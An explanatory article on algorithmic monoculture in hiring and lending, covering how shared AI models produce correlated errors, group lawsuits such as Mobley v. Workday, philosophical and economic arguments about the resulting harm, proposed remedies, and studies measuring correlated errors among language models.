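# Shared AI models, correlated errors and collective legal action

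## What does it mean to share a model, and to sue as a group?

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or closely similar ones. Employers, banks and public bodies use AI models to sort people's applications, and many of them use the same few models, so a mistake in one model can affect a person's applications to several organisations. Many legal systems let people sue together over a practice that harmed them all, and job applicants in the United States have begun to do so against a maker of hiring software.

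*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study of 4 million applications, describes how employers screened applicants with software from one vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played short online games that measured traits such as appetite for risk and processing speed. pymetrics stored the results and reused them for any further application within 330 days, so ten employers could all judge an applicant on the same performance. A model turned the results into a score between 0 and 1. About 42% of applications scored under 0.5, which meant "do not recommend", and hiring managers usually did not consider them.

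The chance that all ten applications fail depends on what the employers have in common. If each employer rejected 42% of applicants and their decisions were unrelated, about one applicant in 6,000 would be rejected by all ten. If all ten ran one model on the same stored results, 42% of applicants would be. Real cases lie between the two. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes a man who learned that every firm he had applied to used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down for a mental health condition.

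### Four degrees of sharing

The developer trains a model, the vendor sells a product built on it, and the deployer uses that product to make decisions about people. One company can hold two of these roles. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) defined algorithmic monoculture as decision-makers all relying on exactly the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) widened the term to include systems built in similar ways, such as those trained on the same data. The wider definition fits practice better, but it covers arrangements that differ considerably.

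The closest form of sharing is when two employers use the identical model. An applicant to both gets the same score, and also the same result unless the employers set different cut-offs. At pymetrics, which both developed and sold its models, Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models in use at more than one employer, linking 142 pairs of employers. Very few applicants were assessed by the same model at two employers, so this kind of sharing had little effect in their data. They may have undercounted it, since they could recognise a shared model only by its ID.

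More often, employers use different models from one vendor. pymetrics trained a separate model for each client. The positive examples were the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job at that client, and the negative examples were random profiles from pymetrics' own database. The employer shaped its model mainly by choosing those employees. pymetrics supplied nearly everything else, including the training method and twelve games that were the same for every position. Two such models can have different parameters and still give high scores for the same traits. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) counted 18 vendors of algorithmic pre-employment assessments, some of which already customised their products for each client.

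Competing products can also use the same foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that many organisations adapt or call for their own tasks. The developer is then a separate company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the deployer may not know whose model the product uses. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) gives the example of Cursor, a programming tool that runs largely on Anthropic's models. In hiring, two rival screening products could similarly send each CV to the same model with different instructions. Their results may still differ because of those instructions and any data and cut-offs each vendor adds.

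Finally, models can produce similar results even when different companies built them independently. The developers may have trained them on overlapping data or copied the same methods. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) give the example of the software US colleges use to manage enrolment. Between five and ten prominent vendors sell it, and they work in much the same way, so a student unlike those colleges have dealt with before may do badly with all of them.

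| Degree of sharing | Common element | Developer | Vendor | Deployers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical model | The model itself | One company | Often the same company | Several employers |
| Different models, one vendor | Inputs, training method, some data | One company | Often the same company | Several employers, each with its own model |
| Products on one foundation model | The underlying model | One company | Several, often competitors | Customers of each product |
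| Independently built models that agree | Similar data or methods, no common supplier | Several | Several | Customers of each product |

When every score comes from an identical model, a rejected applicant can point to one company as the source, which isn't possible when the models were built independently, however closely their scores agree.

### How concentrated use is

The available figures on hiring software are better evidence that it is widely used than that a few vendors dominate the market. Over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, according to Bommasani and colleagues in the pymetrics study. HireVue, which sells video interviews and assessments, served more than 60% of the Fortune 100 in May 2023, up from the roughly 30% it reported in 2021. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection*, which summarizes the study, says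 that most employers rely on the same few vendors but gives no market shares.

Vendors' own figures are large but hard to interpret. Workday (2026), which sells personnel and finance software, reported that its Recruiting Agent supported 14 million hiring processes in one quarter. A year earlier, Workday (2025) reported more than 11,000 customer organisations, including over 60% of the Fortune 500, but that count covers all its products, and some of those customers may not use Workday to screen applicants.

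No regulator seems to publish market shares for hiring software, and private counts are unreliable. ResumeGeni's *ATS Market Share 2026* (2026) is based on the careers pages of 256 top-rated employers and warns that its estimates may not reflect market share across all employers. In *Workday isn't 75% of the ATS market. I checked 337 companies*, Zahiri, the founder of a rival firm, rejects his earlier count, which put Workday's share of large employers at 75.4%. Both sources count applicant tracking systems, which receive and file applications. An employer can use one without having it score applicants.

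How much a vendor's share matters also depends on whether anyone at the employer considers anything besides the score. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired*. Its key finding, quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, was that many probably rely on software alone for some decisions.

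The evidence on foundation models is firmer, though still partial. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a University of Cambridge survey, found that 76% of financial firms use OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. These shares add up to 168%, so many firms use more than one developer. The survey also found that 63% run internal workflows on external foundation models, which makes the deployer its own vendor. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) similarly found that the three largest outside providers made up 44% of all the model providers that firms named. The Bank planned a new edition for 2026.

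Brookings reports that Anthropic held 40% of the enterprise market as a whole at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, and deserves less weight than a regulator's. *AI agents*, published by France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, in July 2026, puts the same three companies' combined share of the market for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps, at more than 84%. That figure is not specific to businesses and, according to BTW Media, is based on worldwide data for May 2026 from the analytics firm Sensor Tower.

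*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) gives the most detailed scholarly figures on market concentration. It uses records from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than four hundred models. OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's model use and probably over-represents software developers. The paper measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared percentage shares, which reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Measured by spending, the index across model developers rose from 1,996 in January 2024 to 3,436 in April 2026. Measured by tokens, the units of text that models process, it fell from 1,509 to 1,117, because cheap open-weight models account for much of the volume but little of the spending.

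Dividing the index by 10,000 also gives the chance that two randomly drawn dollars or tokens went to the same developer or model. Two dollars spent through OpenRouter in April 2026 had a 34% chance of reaching the same developer, but only about a 10% chance of reaching the same model. For two tokens, the figures are 11% and 3%. Individual users mix models freely, but Borri and colleagues found that only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more.

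None of these shares is stable. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) notes that market-share data are hard to obtain and that a model usually stays at the frontier of quality and price for only a few months. This turnover limits how long one model's flaws can last, but it does less to create variety, because deployers who all move to the next leading model still share a model.

### Correlated errors

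Errors are correlated when they fall on the same cases more often than independent errors would. Suppose two deployers each err with probability *p*, and let *r* be the correlation between their errors, running from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always on the same people). Then

P(both err) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the rate at which both would err if their errors were independent, and the second is the excess over that rate. The formula rearranges the definition of correlation: *r* is the covariance of the two errors, P(both err) − *p*², divided by the variance of each, *p*(1 − *p*). With an error rate of 10%, the formula gives the following.

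| *r* | Both err | Exactly one errs | Neither errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 85.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

At every level of correlation, there are 20 errors for every 100 people who face both deployers, but higher correlation concentrates those errors on fewer people. At *r* = 0.5, 14.5% of people experience at least one error, compared with 19% when errors are independent. But more than five times as many experience an error at both deployers and have no other deployer to go to.

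Bommasani and colleagues (2022) measure the effect as a ratio, dividing the observed rate of failure everywhere by the rate expected from independent decisions. In the table, that ratio is 5.5 at *r* = 0.5 and 10 at *r* = 1. If *r* stays at 0.5, the ratio rises as models make fewer errors. At an error rate of 1%, both deployers err on about 0.5% of people, which is about 50 times the independent rate. A high ratio can therefore describe a rare harm, so it should be reported with the percentage. For three or more deployers, the correlation between each pair no longer determines how often all of them fail together, so researchers compare the observed rate directly with the rate expected from independent decisions.

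The same arithmetic works for rejections, with *p* as the rejection rate, but a rejection need not be an error. Suppose half of all applicants are qualified, and two employers each independently misjudge 10% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones. Each employer then rejects half of its applicants. Both reject the same person 41% of the time, compared with 25% if their decisions were independent, and the correlation between their decisions is 0.64. Their decisions are correlated because both employers are mostly right, even though the correlation between their errors is zero. In hiring, there is often no settled fact about who was qualified, so a study may be able to measure correlated outcomes but not correlated errors.

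### Suing as a group

A person wrongly rejected by several deployers seldom has a claim worth bringing alone, because legal fees and a statistician's report can cost more than a court would award for one missed interview. Ten thousand applicants can share the cost of a single report. They also need one another's records, because one applicant sees only their own rejections and cannot tell whether the model marks down people over 40 or whether better candidates applied. A pattern of age bias shows up only in data on many applicants, which vendors and deployers hold.

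Group claims are also meant to deter. A company that expects no lawsuits has little financial reason to look for errors in its model, and the prospect of paying everyone affected gives it a reason. The same prospect can push a company with a good defence into settling, which is a long-standing complaint about group litigation.

The main forms differ in who sues and in how people come to belong to the group:

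- In a class action, a US suit, a few people represent a whole group, and in damages cases the result binds every member who does not opt out.
- In a collective action, the US form for federal age discrimination claims, only people who opt in take part.
- In a representative action, the European Union's form, an approved body such as a consumer organisation sues on behalf of consumers.

The difference between opting out and opting in matters a lot here, because applicants may not know that software screened them, or whose software it was. *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit over Workday's screening tools, is proceeding in part as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Workday told the court that about 1.1 billion applications had been rejected through its system in the period at issue, according to the law blog Labor and Employment Law Insights. Applicants who never hear of the case,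 or never reply to a notice, are not part of the collective action.

Similar results alone also do not entitle people to sue together. A court must first allow the case to proceed for the group, a step called certification, and the legal tests for it depend on what the members' claims have in common. If every employer used the identical model, examining it once could resolve much of the case for everyone. Applicants to companies that built separate models may have only a correlation to show, which does not prove that any two of the companies followed a common practice.

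## Why would a shared model make errors coincide, and is that harmful?

Models built from the same material tend to fail on the same people because they all lack whatever the material lacks. Bommasani and colleagues proposed this in 2022 as the component-sharing hypothesis. They predicted that the more components decision-makers' systems share, such as training data or a foundation model, the more people will fail with every system. Experiments only partly support the hypothesis. Whether coinciding errors do harm is a separate dispute, which depends largely on whether the number of jobs is fixed.

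### How sharing spreads an error

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish two reasons why a trained model can be wrong about a person. The developer's data may contain nothing useful about similar people. Or the data may be adequate, but random choices in training, such as the model's starting parameters, may happen to produce a model that is wrong about that person. Models trained on the same data share its gaps, but the random choices differ between training runs.

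Suppose people with an unusual but good career history make up one in 1,000 applicants, and a vendor trains its models on 1,000 past applications drawn at random. There is a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) that the data include nobody with that history. If that happens, every model trained on those data lacks evidence that such applicants can do the job. The models may all reject these applicants while scoring well on overall accuracy, and retraining on the same data with new random choices will not help.

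Bommasani and colleagues tested the hypothesis on German credit records and US census data. They trained separate models to predict different facts about the same people, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. The models either all learned from the same people's records or each learned from its own random sample of the same size. Error rates were almost identical in the two setups, but models trained on the same records generally failed together more often. This gap closed as the samples grew. The effect was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, which showed almost no excess of shared failures even where the same individuals failed repeatedly.

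Their results for foundation models were mixed. They used CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to predict whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Contrary to the hypothesis, models trained from scratch on the celebrity photographs failed together more often than models built on CLIP. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the models trained from scratch had all picked up quirks of one small dataset, which CLIP's much broader training data helped to correct. Adapting a foundation model by training only a final layer produced more joint failures than retraining all of it, for both CLIP and the language model RoBERTa.

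A shared foundation model can still make joint failures more likely, as Cohen and colleagues show mathematically. Suppose half of all possible foundation models lead to products that misjudge a certain applicant 20% of the time, and the other half lead to products that never do. On average, a product then misjudges this applicant 10% of the time. If five vendors each build on a different foundation model, all five products fail the applicant with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five build on the same one, the probability is half of 0.2⁵, or 16 in 100,000. Sharing a model raises the probability of joint failure more when foundation models differ more in how they treat a person.

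### A better ranking can lead to worse hires

Employers can also lose by sharing a hiring tool, even when it is the best one available. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show this with a model of two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. Hiring then goes as follows.

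1. Each firm chooses how to rank the candidates. It can use its own recruiters or buy a ranking from a vendor. Both kinds of ranking contain mistakes, but the vendor's algorithm makes fewer. The two firms' recruiters make their mistakes independently, while the algorithm gives both firms the same list.
2. A random draw decides which firm hires first.
3. The first firm hires the candidate at the top of its list. The second hires the highest candidate on its own list who is still available.

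To see what can go wrong, suppose one of three candidates, A, would be an excellent hire and the other two are equally mediocre. Recruiters rank A first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. When A isn't ranked first, A is equally likely to come second or third.

If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires A 85% of the time, because A tops the list 70% of the time and comes second in half of the remaining cases. If both use recruiters, the first firm hires A 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm uses a separate ranking and hires A 70% of the time, because A is at the top in 60% of cases and in another 10% the only candidate above A has just taken the other job. With recruiters, one of the firms therefore hires A 88% of the time (60% plus 70% of the remaining 40%), which is more often than with the algorithm, even though each recruiter is less accurate.

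The firms will nevertheless both choose the algorithm. These are a firm's chances of hiring A, before it knows which firm will hire first:

| | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

A firm gains by switching to the algorithm whatever its rival does. So both switch, and each ends up with a 42.5% chance instead of the 44% it could have had. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which adding a road slows every driver.

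They prove that such a case always exists if two conditions hold. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list must be better on average than that list's second name. This makes a fresh list more useful to the second firm than the next name on the list its rival has already used. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when the first firm's ranking was less accurate, because more good candidates are then left.

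The proof starts with an algorithm as accurate as the recruiters and gradually raises its accuracy. At equal accuracy, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own recruiters, by the first condition. When the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, it does equally well with either while its rival uses the algorithm. By the second condition, it would do better if both firms used recruiters. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than that, both firms strictly prefer to adopt it, but they are still worse off than if both had kept their recruiters.

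Sharing the algorithm is harmful only within a range of accuracies. In the example with A, at least one firm keeps its recruiters if the algorithm finds A less than about 67% of the time, and sharing gives better results than two sets of recruiters once the algorithm finds A more than 76% of the time. The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are also small. In one case with three candidates, sharing lowers the total value of the firms' hires by about 4%, and in another with three firms and four candidates, each firm's result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under Plackett-Luce, a standard statistical model of rankings, sharing makes no difference. The result therefore shows that a more accurate tool need not improve hiring overall, but it gives little reason to expect a large loss.

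### When exclusion becomes a wrong

For applicants, the best-known objection comes from Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*. They first concede, as many critics of algorithms would not, that one arbitrary rejection usually wrongs nobody. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is choosing badly, but this mostly harms the firm, and employers have no general duty to applicants to pursue the firm's interests efficiently. Rejecting someone for their race does wrong them, but the wrong is the racial discrimination, which would remain even if the policy were profitable.

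The position changes when a whole sector uses the same arbitrary rule. Managers have different quirks, so a person rejected by one can succeed with another. If one algorithm replaces them, its quirks can shut the same person out of a large share of the available jobs or loans. Harm on that scale needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none, since it doesn't even serve the employer. Creel and Hellman extend the argument to different algorithms based on the same data. They also note that an algorithm can pass the usual statistical tests of fairness between groups and still misjudge the same individuals everywhere. Their remedy focuses more on breaking up the repetition than on making each decision less arbitrary.

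Bommasani and colleagues reach a similar view from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's account of equality, on which a just society is one whose members can deal with each other as equals. Losing one job does not threaten that standing, but being shut out of all work, all credit or all education does. On this account, the harm has a threshold and becomes severe when the last option disappears. But Bommasani and colleagues concede that some applicants must be rejected everywhere if there are more applicants than jobs, and that some people deserve to be rejected everywhere, such as would-be lawyers who have not passed the bar exam.

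### The reply from a fixed number of jobs

Raghavan later developed that concession into a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, written with Brian Hedden. They argue that sharing an algorithm does not leave more people without work, because it does not change the number of jobs. Rejection by one firm also does not mean rejection by the next, because the runner-up at the first firm is the top remaining candidate at the second, which uses the same list.

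Their example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each, with Firm 1 going first. Nothing is known about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely. Under monoculture there are six possible rankings, and C goes without a job in two of the six, those that put C last (A, B, C and B, A, C).

Under polyculture each firm has its own ranking, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 combinations. C can miss out in two ways:

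- Firm 1 hires A and Firm 2 prefers B to C. Two of Firm 1's six rankings have A at the top, and three of Firm 2's six place B above C, which makes 6 combinations.
- Firm 1 hires B and Firm 2 prefers A to C. This also happens in 6 combinations.

The total is 12 in 36. C's chance of being left without a job is one third in both systems.

The arithmetic is right, but the result follows from the set-up. Two of the three interchangeable candidates get jobs, so each must miss out a third of the time however the firms choose. The example refutes the claim that sharing a model excludes more people, but it cannot show whether sharing excludes the wrong people, because no candidate in it is better than another.

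Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, address that question with a model of a large job market. Firms estimate each applicant's true value with some error. Under monoculture all firms share the same estimates, while under polyculture each firm makes its own. A firm makes an offer to everyone whose estimate is above its cut-off, and applicants accept the offer they like best. When firms share estimates, the same applicants get many offers but can accept only one each. Firms therefore lower their cut-offs to fill their places, and the market hires as many people as it would under polyculture.

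It hires different people, though. The table applies Peng and Garg's formulas to a market with 25 firms and half as many places as applicants. True values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and errors from −0.5 to 0.5.

| Applicant's true rank | Gets a job: shared estimate | Gets a job: independent estimates | Gets first-choice job: shared | Gets first-choice job: independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 90% | over 99.9% | 90% | 44% |
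| 60th percentile | 60% | 98% | 60% | 14% |
| 30th percentile | 30% | 0% | 30% | 0% |

With independent estimates, an applicant needs only one firm to judge them highly. Over 25 estimates, even an applicant slightly above average will almost certainly get one very favourable one, while a weak applicant's best estimate still falls short. With a shared estimate, each applicant gets only one chance. On these figures, the same number of applicants go without a job either way, but the share of all applicants who belong in the top half and still go without one is about 12.5% under monoculture, compared with 1.4% under polyculture.

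Successful applicants do better under monoculture. An estimate good enough for one firm is good enough for all, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. Under polyculture, most people get a job at a firm lower on their list. An applicant at the 60th percentile has a 60% chance of getting their first choice under monoculture, but is nearly certain to get some job under polyculture. Someone who can't afford to be out of work would presumably prefer polyculture. Sending more applications helps only under polyculture, so polyculture favours people with the money and time to send them. Peng and Garg cite US college admissions, where students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

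The contrast in the table is extreme because it assumes that independent firms are as accurate as the shared algorithm and that their errors are unrelated. Hedden and Raghavan object that human recruiters make correlated errors too, such as overrating attractive candidates and underrating those with a foreign accent. The contrast also depends on very large errors being rare. If they are common, the luckiest applicants win, and polyculture with many firms becomes no better than drawing names at random. However, Peng and Garg found the same pattern as in the table when they simulated applicants who tended to prefer the same firms.

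Hedden and Raghavan also answer other versions of the objection. One is that a single algorithm might shut out a whole social group, while 90 different algorithms are unlikely to all rank that group last. They reply that 90 algorithms can exclude people without ranking them last. Someone every algorithm ranks second can go without a job if every firm has a different first choice. Which system is riskier for groups depends on how biased the algorithms are. Monoculture is certain to shut a group out if each algorithm has an extreme bias against some group, but only polyculture could do so if none has. They add that bias is easier to detect in a single algorithm.

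Another version is that the same algorithm might leave the same people out of work year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and experience, and that polyculture can be just as rigid. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, so they hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms hire C and A, and B is out of work again. This reply is fair for careers but weaker for a single job search. At pymetrics, for example, an applicant's game results were stored for 330 days, and nothing the applicant learned in that time could change them.

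Hedden and Raghavan find no clear advantage for either a single algorithm or polyculture when applicants try to game the system. They accept that one algorithm is easier to game than many, but point out that under polyculture an applicant can still pick one firm and game its algorithm.

### Where the reply stops

The reply depends on firms adjusting their pass marks until they have filled their places. If pass marks are fixed, the number of people excluded does depend on whether firms share a model. Hedden and Raghavan accept this, but say that a theoretical model of hiring with fixed pass marks assumes there are more jobs under polyculture.

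That answers the point about jobs, but many hiring algorithms only decide whose application a person will read, often with a fixed pass mark such as the 0.5 at pymetrics. At this stage, ten independent models would let through more applicants than one model used ten times. The number of jobs is still limited, so most of the additional applicants would be turned down later. Hedden and Raghavan think that passing the screen is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, apart from some encouragement and interview practice. Creel sees human consideration as the opportunity itself. This disagreement affects how to interpret screening data, because a high rate of systemic rejection shows that many people never reached a human reader, but not whether more of them ended up unemployed.

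Outside hiring, there may be no fixed number of places. Hedden and Raghavan treat lending as similar to hiring, because lenders have a limited amount to lend and a borrower needs only one mortgage. That is reasonable for a bank that has reached the limit of its funds. But a lender that approves everyone above a certain score, and raises more money when it needs to, is closer to applying a fixed pass mark, as is a public body that must pay a benefit to everyone who qualifies. If three such lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good borrowers, all three refuse one good borrower in 1,000 when their errors are independent, and one in ten when they share the same errors. No one else receives the loans that these borrowers lose. Hedden and Raghavan leave the question open for medicine and criminal justice, because decisions there have a different structure.

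Hedden and Raghavan consider one form of information loss perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture. A firm learns how good someone is only by hiring them. If every firm relies on the same estimate and it is too low, nobody hires the person or discovers the mistake. In their simulation of 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates, firms always chose whoever looked best so far. Firms that began with independent information made better hires in total than firms that began with the same information, and together they misjudged fewer candidates by the end. This held even though the limited supply of top candidates forced firms under monoculture to try people lower on the list.

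Competition should limit the damage. A firm that finds good people whom the common algorithm overlooks can hire them without competing for them, which gives it a reason to look. Hedden and Raghavan cite a proof that, when firms may choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the best possible result is at most twice as good as the one they reach. That still allows a serious loss, though Hedden and Raghavan expect it to be much smaller in ordinary cases. The proof also concerns only the total quality of hires, so any particular applicant could still be overlooked.

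### Ways to break the correlation

Randomising decisions is the simplest remedy. Suppose ten employers share a model with a fixed pass mark, and each gives applicants below it a 10% chance of getting through. Someone who would have been rejected by all ten now has only a 35% chance of that (0.9¹⁰). The employers must draw separately, because if the vendor holds one lottery and sends every employer the result, anyone who loses it is rejected by all ten.

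Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) defend lotteries as a matter of fairness in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. They draw on the philosopher John Broome's view that everyone with a claim to a scarce good should have some chance of getting it. They add that employers who always pick the same candidates stop learning about the rest.

The burden falls on employers, who must spend time on applicants they expect to be weaker, and on stronger applicants, who lose a place when places are limited. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt the argument from fairness. Equal claims may call for equal chances, but job applicants differ in merit, and perhaps the job should go to the person with the strongest claim. Even if chances ought to match merit, spreading them more widely can make the match worse. If two people deserve chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the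 first outright is closer to what they deserve than tossing a coin. This objection is stronger against an even lottery than against one weighted by score, and weaker where the scores are unreliable.

A second option is to replace the single shared algorithm with an ensemble, which combines many algorithms into one, for example by averaging their scores. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulated markets of 1,000 candidates, the ensemble chose the best people, independent firms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. The ensemble did best because every decision used all the available information, whereas each independent firm used only its own.

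An ensemble is expensive because someone has to build and maintain all the component algorithms, each perhaps with its own test or data source, although any one of them may add little to the others. Combining the views of human recruiters would mean asking every recruiter about every candidate, which is the work that employers bought an algorithm to avoid. An ensemble makes fewer errors, but they remain correlated because each one still affects the applicant at every employer that uses the ensemble.

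The newest proposals change how developers train the models. Cohen and colleagues ask whether a developer with one dataset can produce several models that are each accurate and seldom all wrong about the same person. The most direct method is to train each model on separate data. If one model misjudges a person with probability *q*, then *k* models trained on independent samples all do so with probability *qᵏ*. At *q* = 10%, three models all misjudge the person one time in 1,000, but training them takes three times as much data as training one.

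A developer who cannot get more data can split the existing data among several models. Each model then learns from less data and will usually be less accurate. For two models, Cohen and colleagues show that the rate at which both fail on the same person can still be lower than the error rate guaranteed for one model trained on all the data. Their result assumes that some model of the chosen type could classify everyone correctly. Without that assumption, the two models may make the same mistakes even though they were trained on separate halves of the data.

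Their more surprising method trains all the models on the same data. It requires a replicable training procedure, meaning one that, if its random choices are held constant, gives the same verdict on a person for almost any sample of data. Errors then depend mainly on the random choices, so running the procedure again with new ones gives the person a real second chance. If the verdict changes between two samples with probability at most *ρ*, the chance that all *k* models fail someone is at most

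(2*q* + √*ρ*)ᵏ

for at least a fraction 1 − √*ρ* of possible samples. With *q* = 5% and *ρ* = 1%, three models all fail the person at most 0.8% of the time, for at least 90% of samples. But the data that such a procedure needs grow roughly with 1/*ρ*², which in this case means a factor in the thousands. Cohen and colleagues conclude that training on separate samples is the better choice in practice unless a developer needs replicability for some other reason.

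Neither method can supply information that the data lack, so only more data will help with the applicants who have the unusual career history. Five times as many records would cut the chance of missing them entirely from 37% to under 1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the data any training method needs to bring the chance of joint failure down to *γ* must grow in proportion to log(1/*γ*). Separate samples also help less when every vendor starts from the same foundation model, because the vendors will all share any gap in that model's training data, even if each collects its own hiring records.

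## How strongly do language models' errors correlate in tests?

Language models from competing companies make the same mistakes much more often than independent models would. In one large test, two models that both got a four-option question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap comes from the models and how much from questions that almost any model would find hard.

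In their 2022 experiments, Bommasani and colleagues could change one factor at a time. Sharing training data had a fairly consistent effect on joint failures, but sharing a foundation model had a mixed one. Even the number of shared parameters predicted joint failures poorly. A method that changed fewer than 0.1% of RoBERTa's parameters led to about as much excess joint failure as retraining all of them. Most later studies compare finished models, often without access to their training data, so they are better at showing how often errors coincide than why.

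### Three ways to measure the overlap

Raw agreement is misleading because accurate models, like accurate employers, agree mostly by both being right. Joint failures can also mislead, because two models may fail together more often than independent errors would predict just because some questions are harder for both. Suppose two models never err on easy questions and err independently on 40% of hard ones. If half the questions are hard, each model errs on 20% of the whole test. Both err on 8%, which is twice the 4% expected from independent errors, and the correlation between their errors is 0.25.

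To exclude agreement on right answers, researchers can count how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. With three wrong options, models choosing among them at random would match one third of the time. This baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, which is rarely true of a well-written test. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong.

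Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a score called CAPA, which adjusts agreement for chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same average accuracy would give the same answer. For two models that are right 80% of the time on four-option questions, it is 0.8 × 0.8 for shared right answers plus 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ for shared wrong ones, or 65.3%. If the models actually give the same answer to 80% of the questions, the score is 0.42. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum. Where possible, the calculation uses the probability a model assigns to each option, because a model that splits 51 to 49 between two options barely differs from one that splits 49 to 51.

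CAPA still treats every question as equally hard. To remove difficulty, researchers borrow a formula from educational testing, known as item response theory:

P(model *j* answers question *i* correctly) = Φ(*aᵢθⱼ* + *dᵢ*)

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *d* is how easy the question is, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the total into a probability. The residual is the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus this probability. If two models' residuals are correlated, the models fail together more often than ability and difficulty predict. In the example with easy and hard questions, the residual correlation would be zero.

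### Results from hundreds of models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using two public leaderboards that store every model's answers. On Hugging Face's leaderboard (349 models, 12,032 questions), the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard (71 models, 14,042 questions), it was 60%. Agreement was above chance for every pair of models on Hugging Face and for 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

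Sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture, which only the Hugging Face data included, raised it by 7.6 points. Even after Kim and colleagues accounted for the developer, more accurate models also agreed more on their errors, especially when both models in a pair were accurate.

Models sold under different names can also be very similar. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. Buying both would have given a customer almost no variety.

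They also had 20 models rate how well the résumé fitted the job description in 1,800 pairs, and rated 450 of the pairs by hand. They defined a model's error as its rating minus the human one. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. That probably overstates the overlap, because any mistake in the human rating becomes part of both models' errors.

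Goel and colleagues found the same link with accuracy in a separate analysis of 130 models. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. CAPA was higher in the more accurate bands.

Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses, for 400 pairs. On average the three were right 92% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. For five small open-weight models, which were right 66% of the time, the correlation was 0.20. Two of the leading models were both wrong on roughly 5% of the response pairs, 7.7 times the 0.6% expected if their errors were independent.

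### Hard questions or shared blind spots

The main objection to these results is that models may fail on the same questions because those questions are hard, rather than because the models share flaws. Goel and colleagues dismissed this objection because CAPA rose only slightly on harder questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) tested it directly by adding question difficulty to an analysis of the same kinds of leaderboard data. Most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

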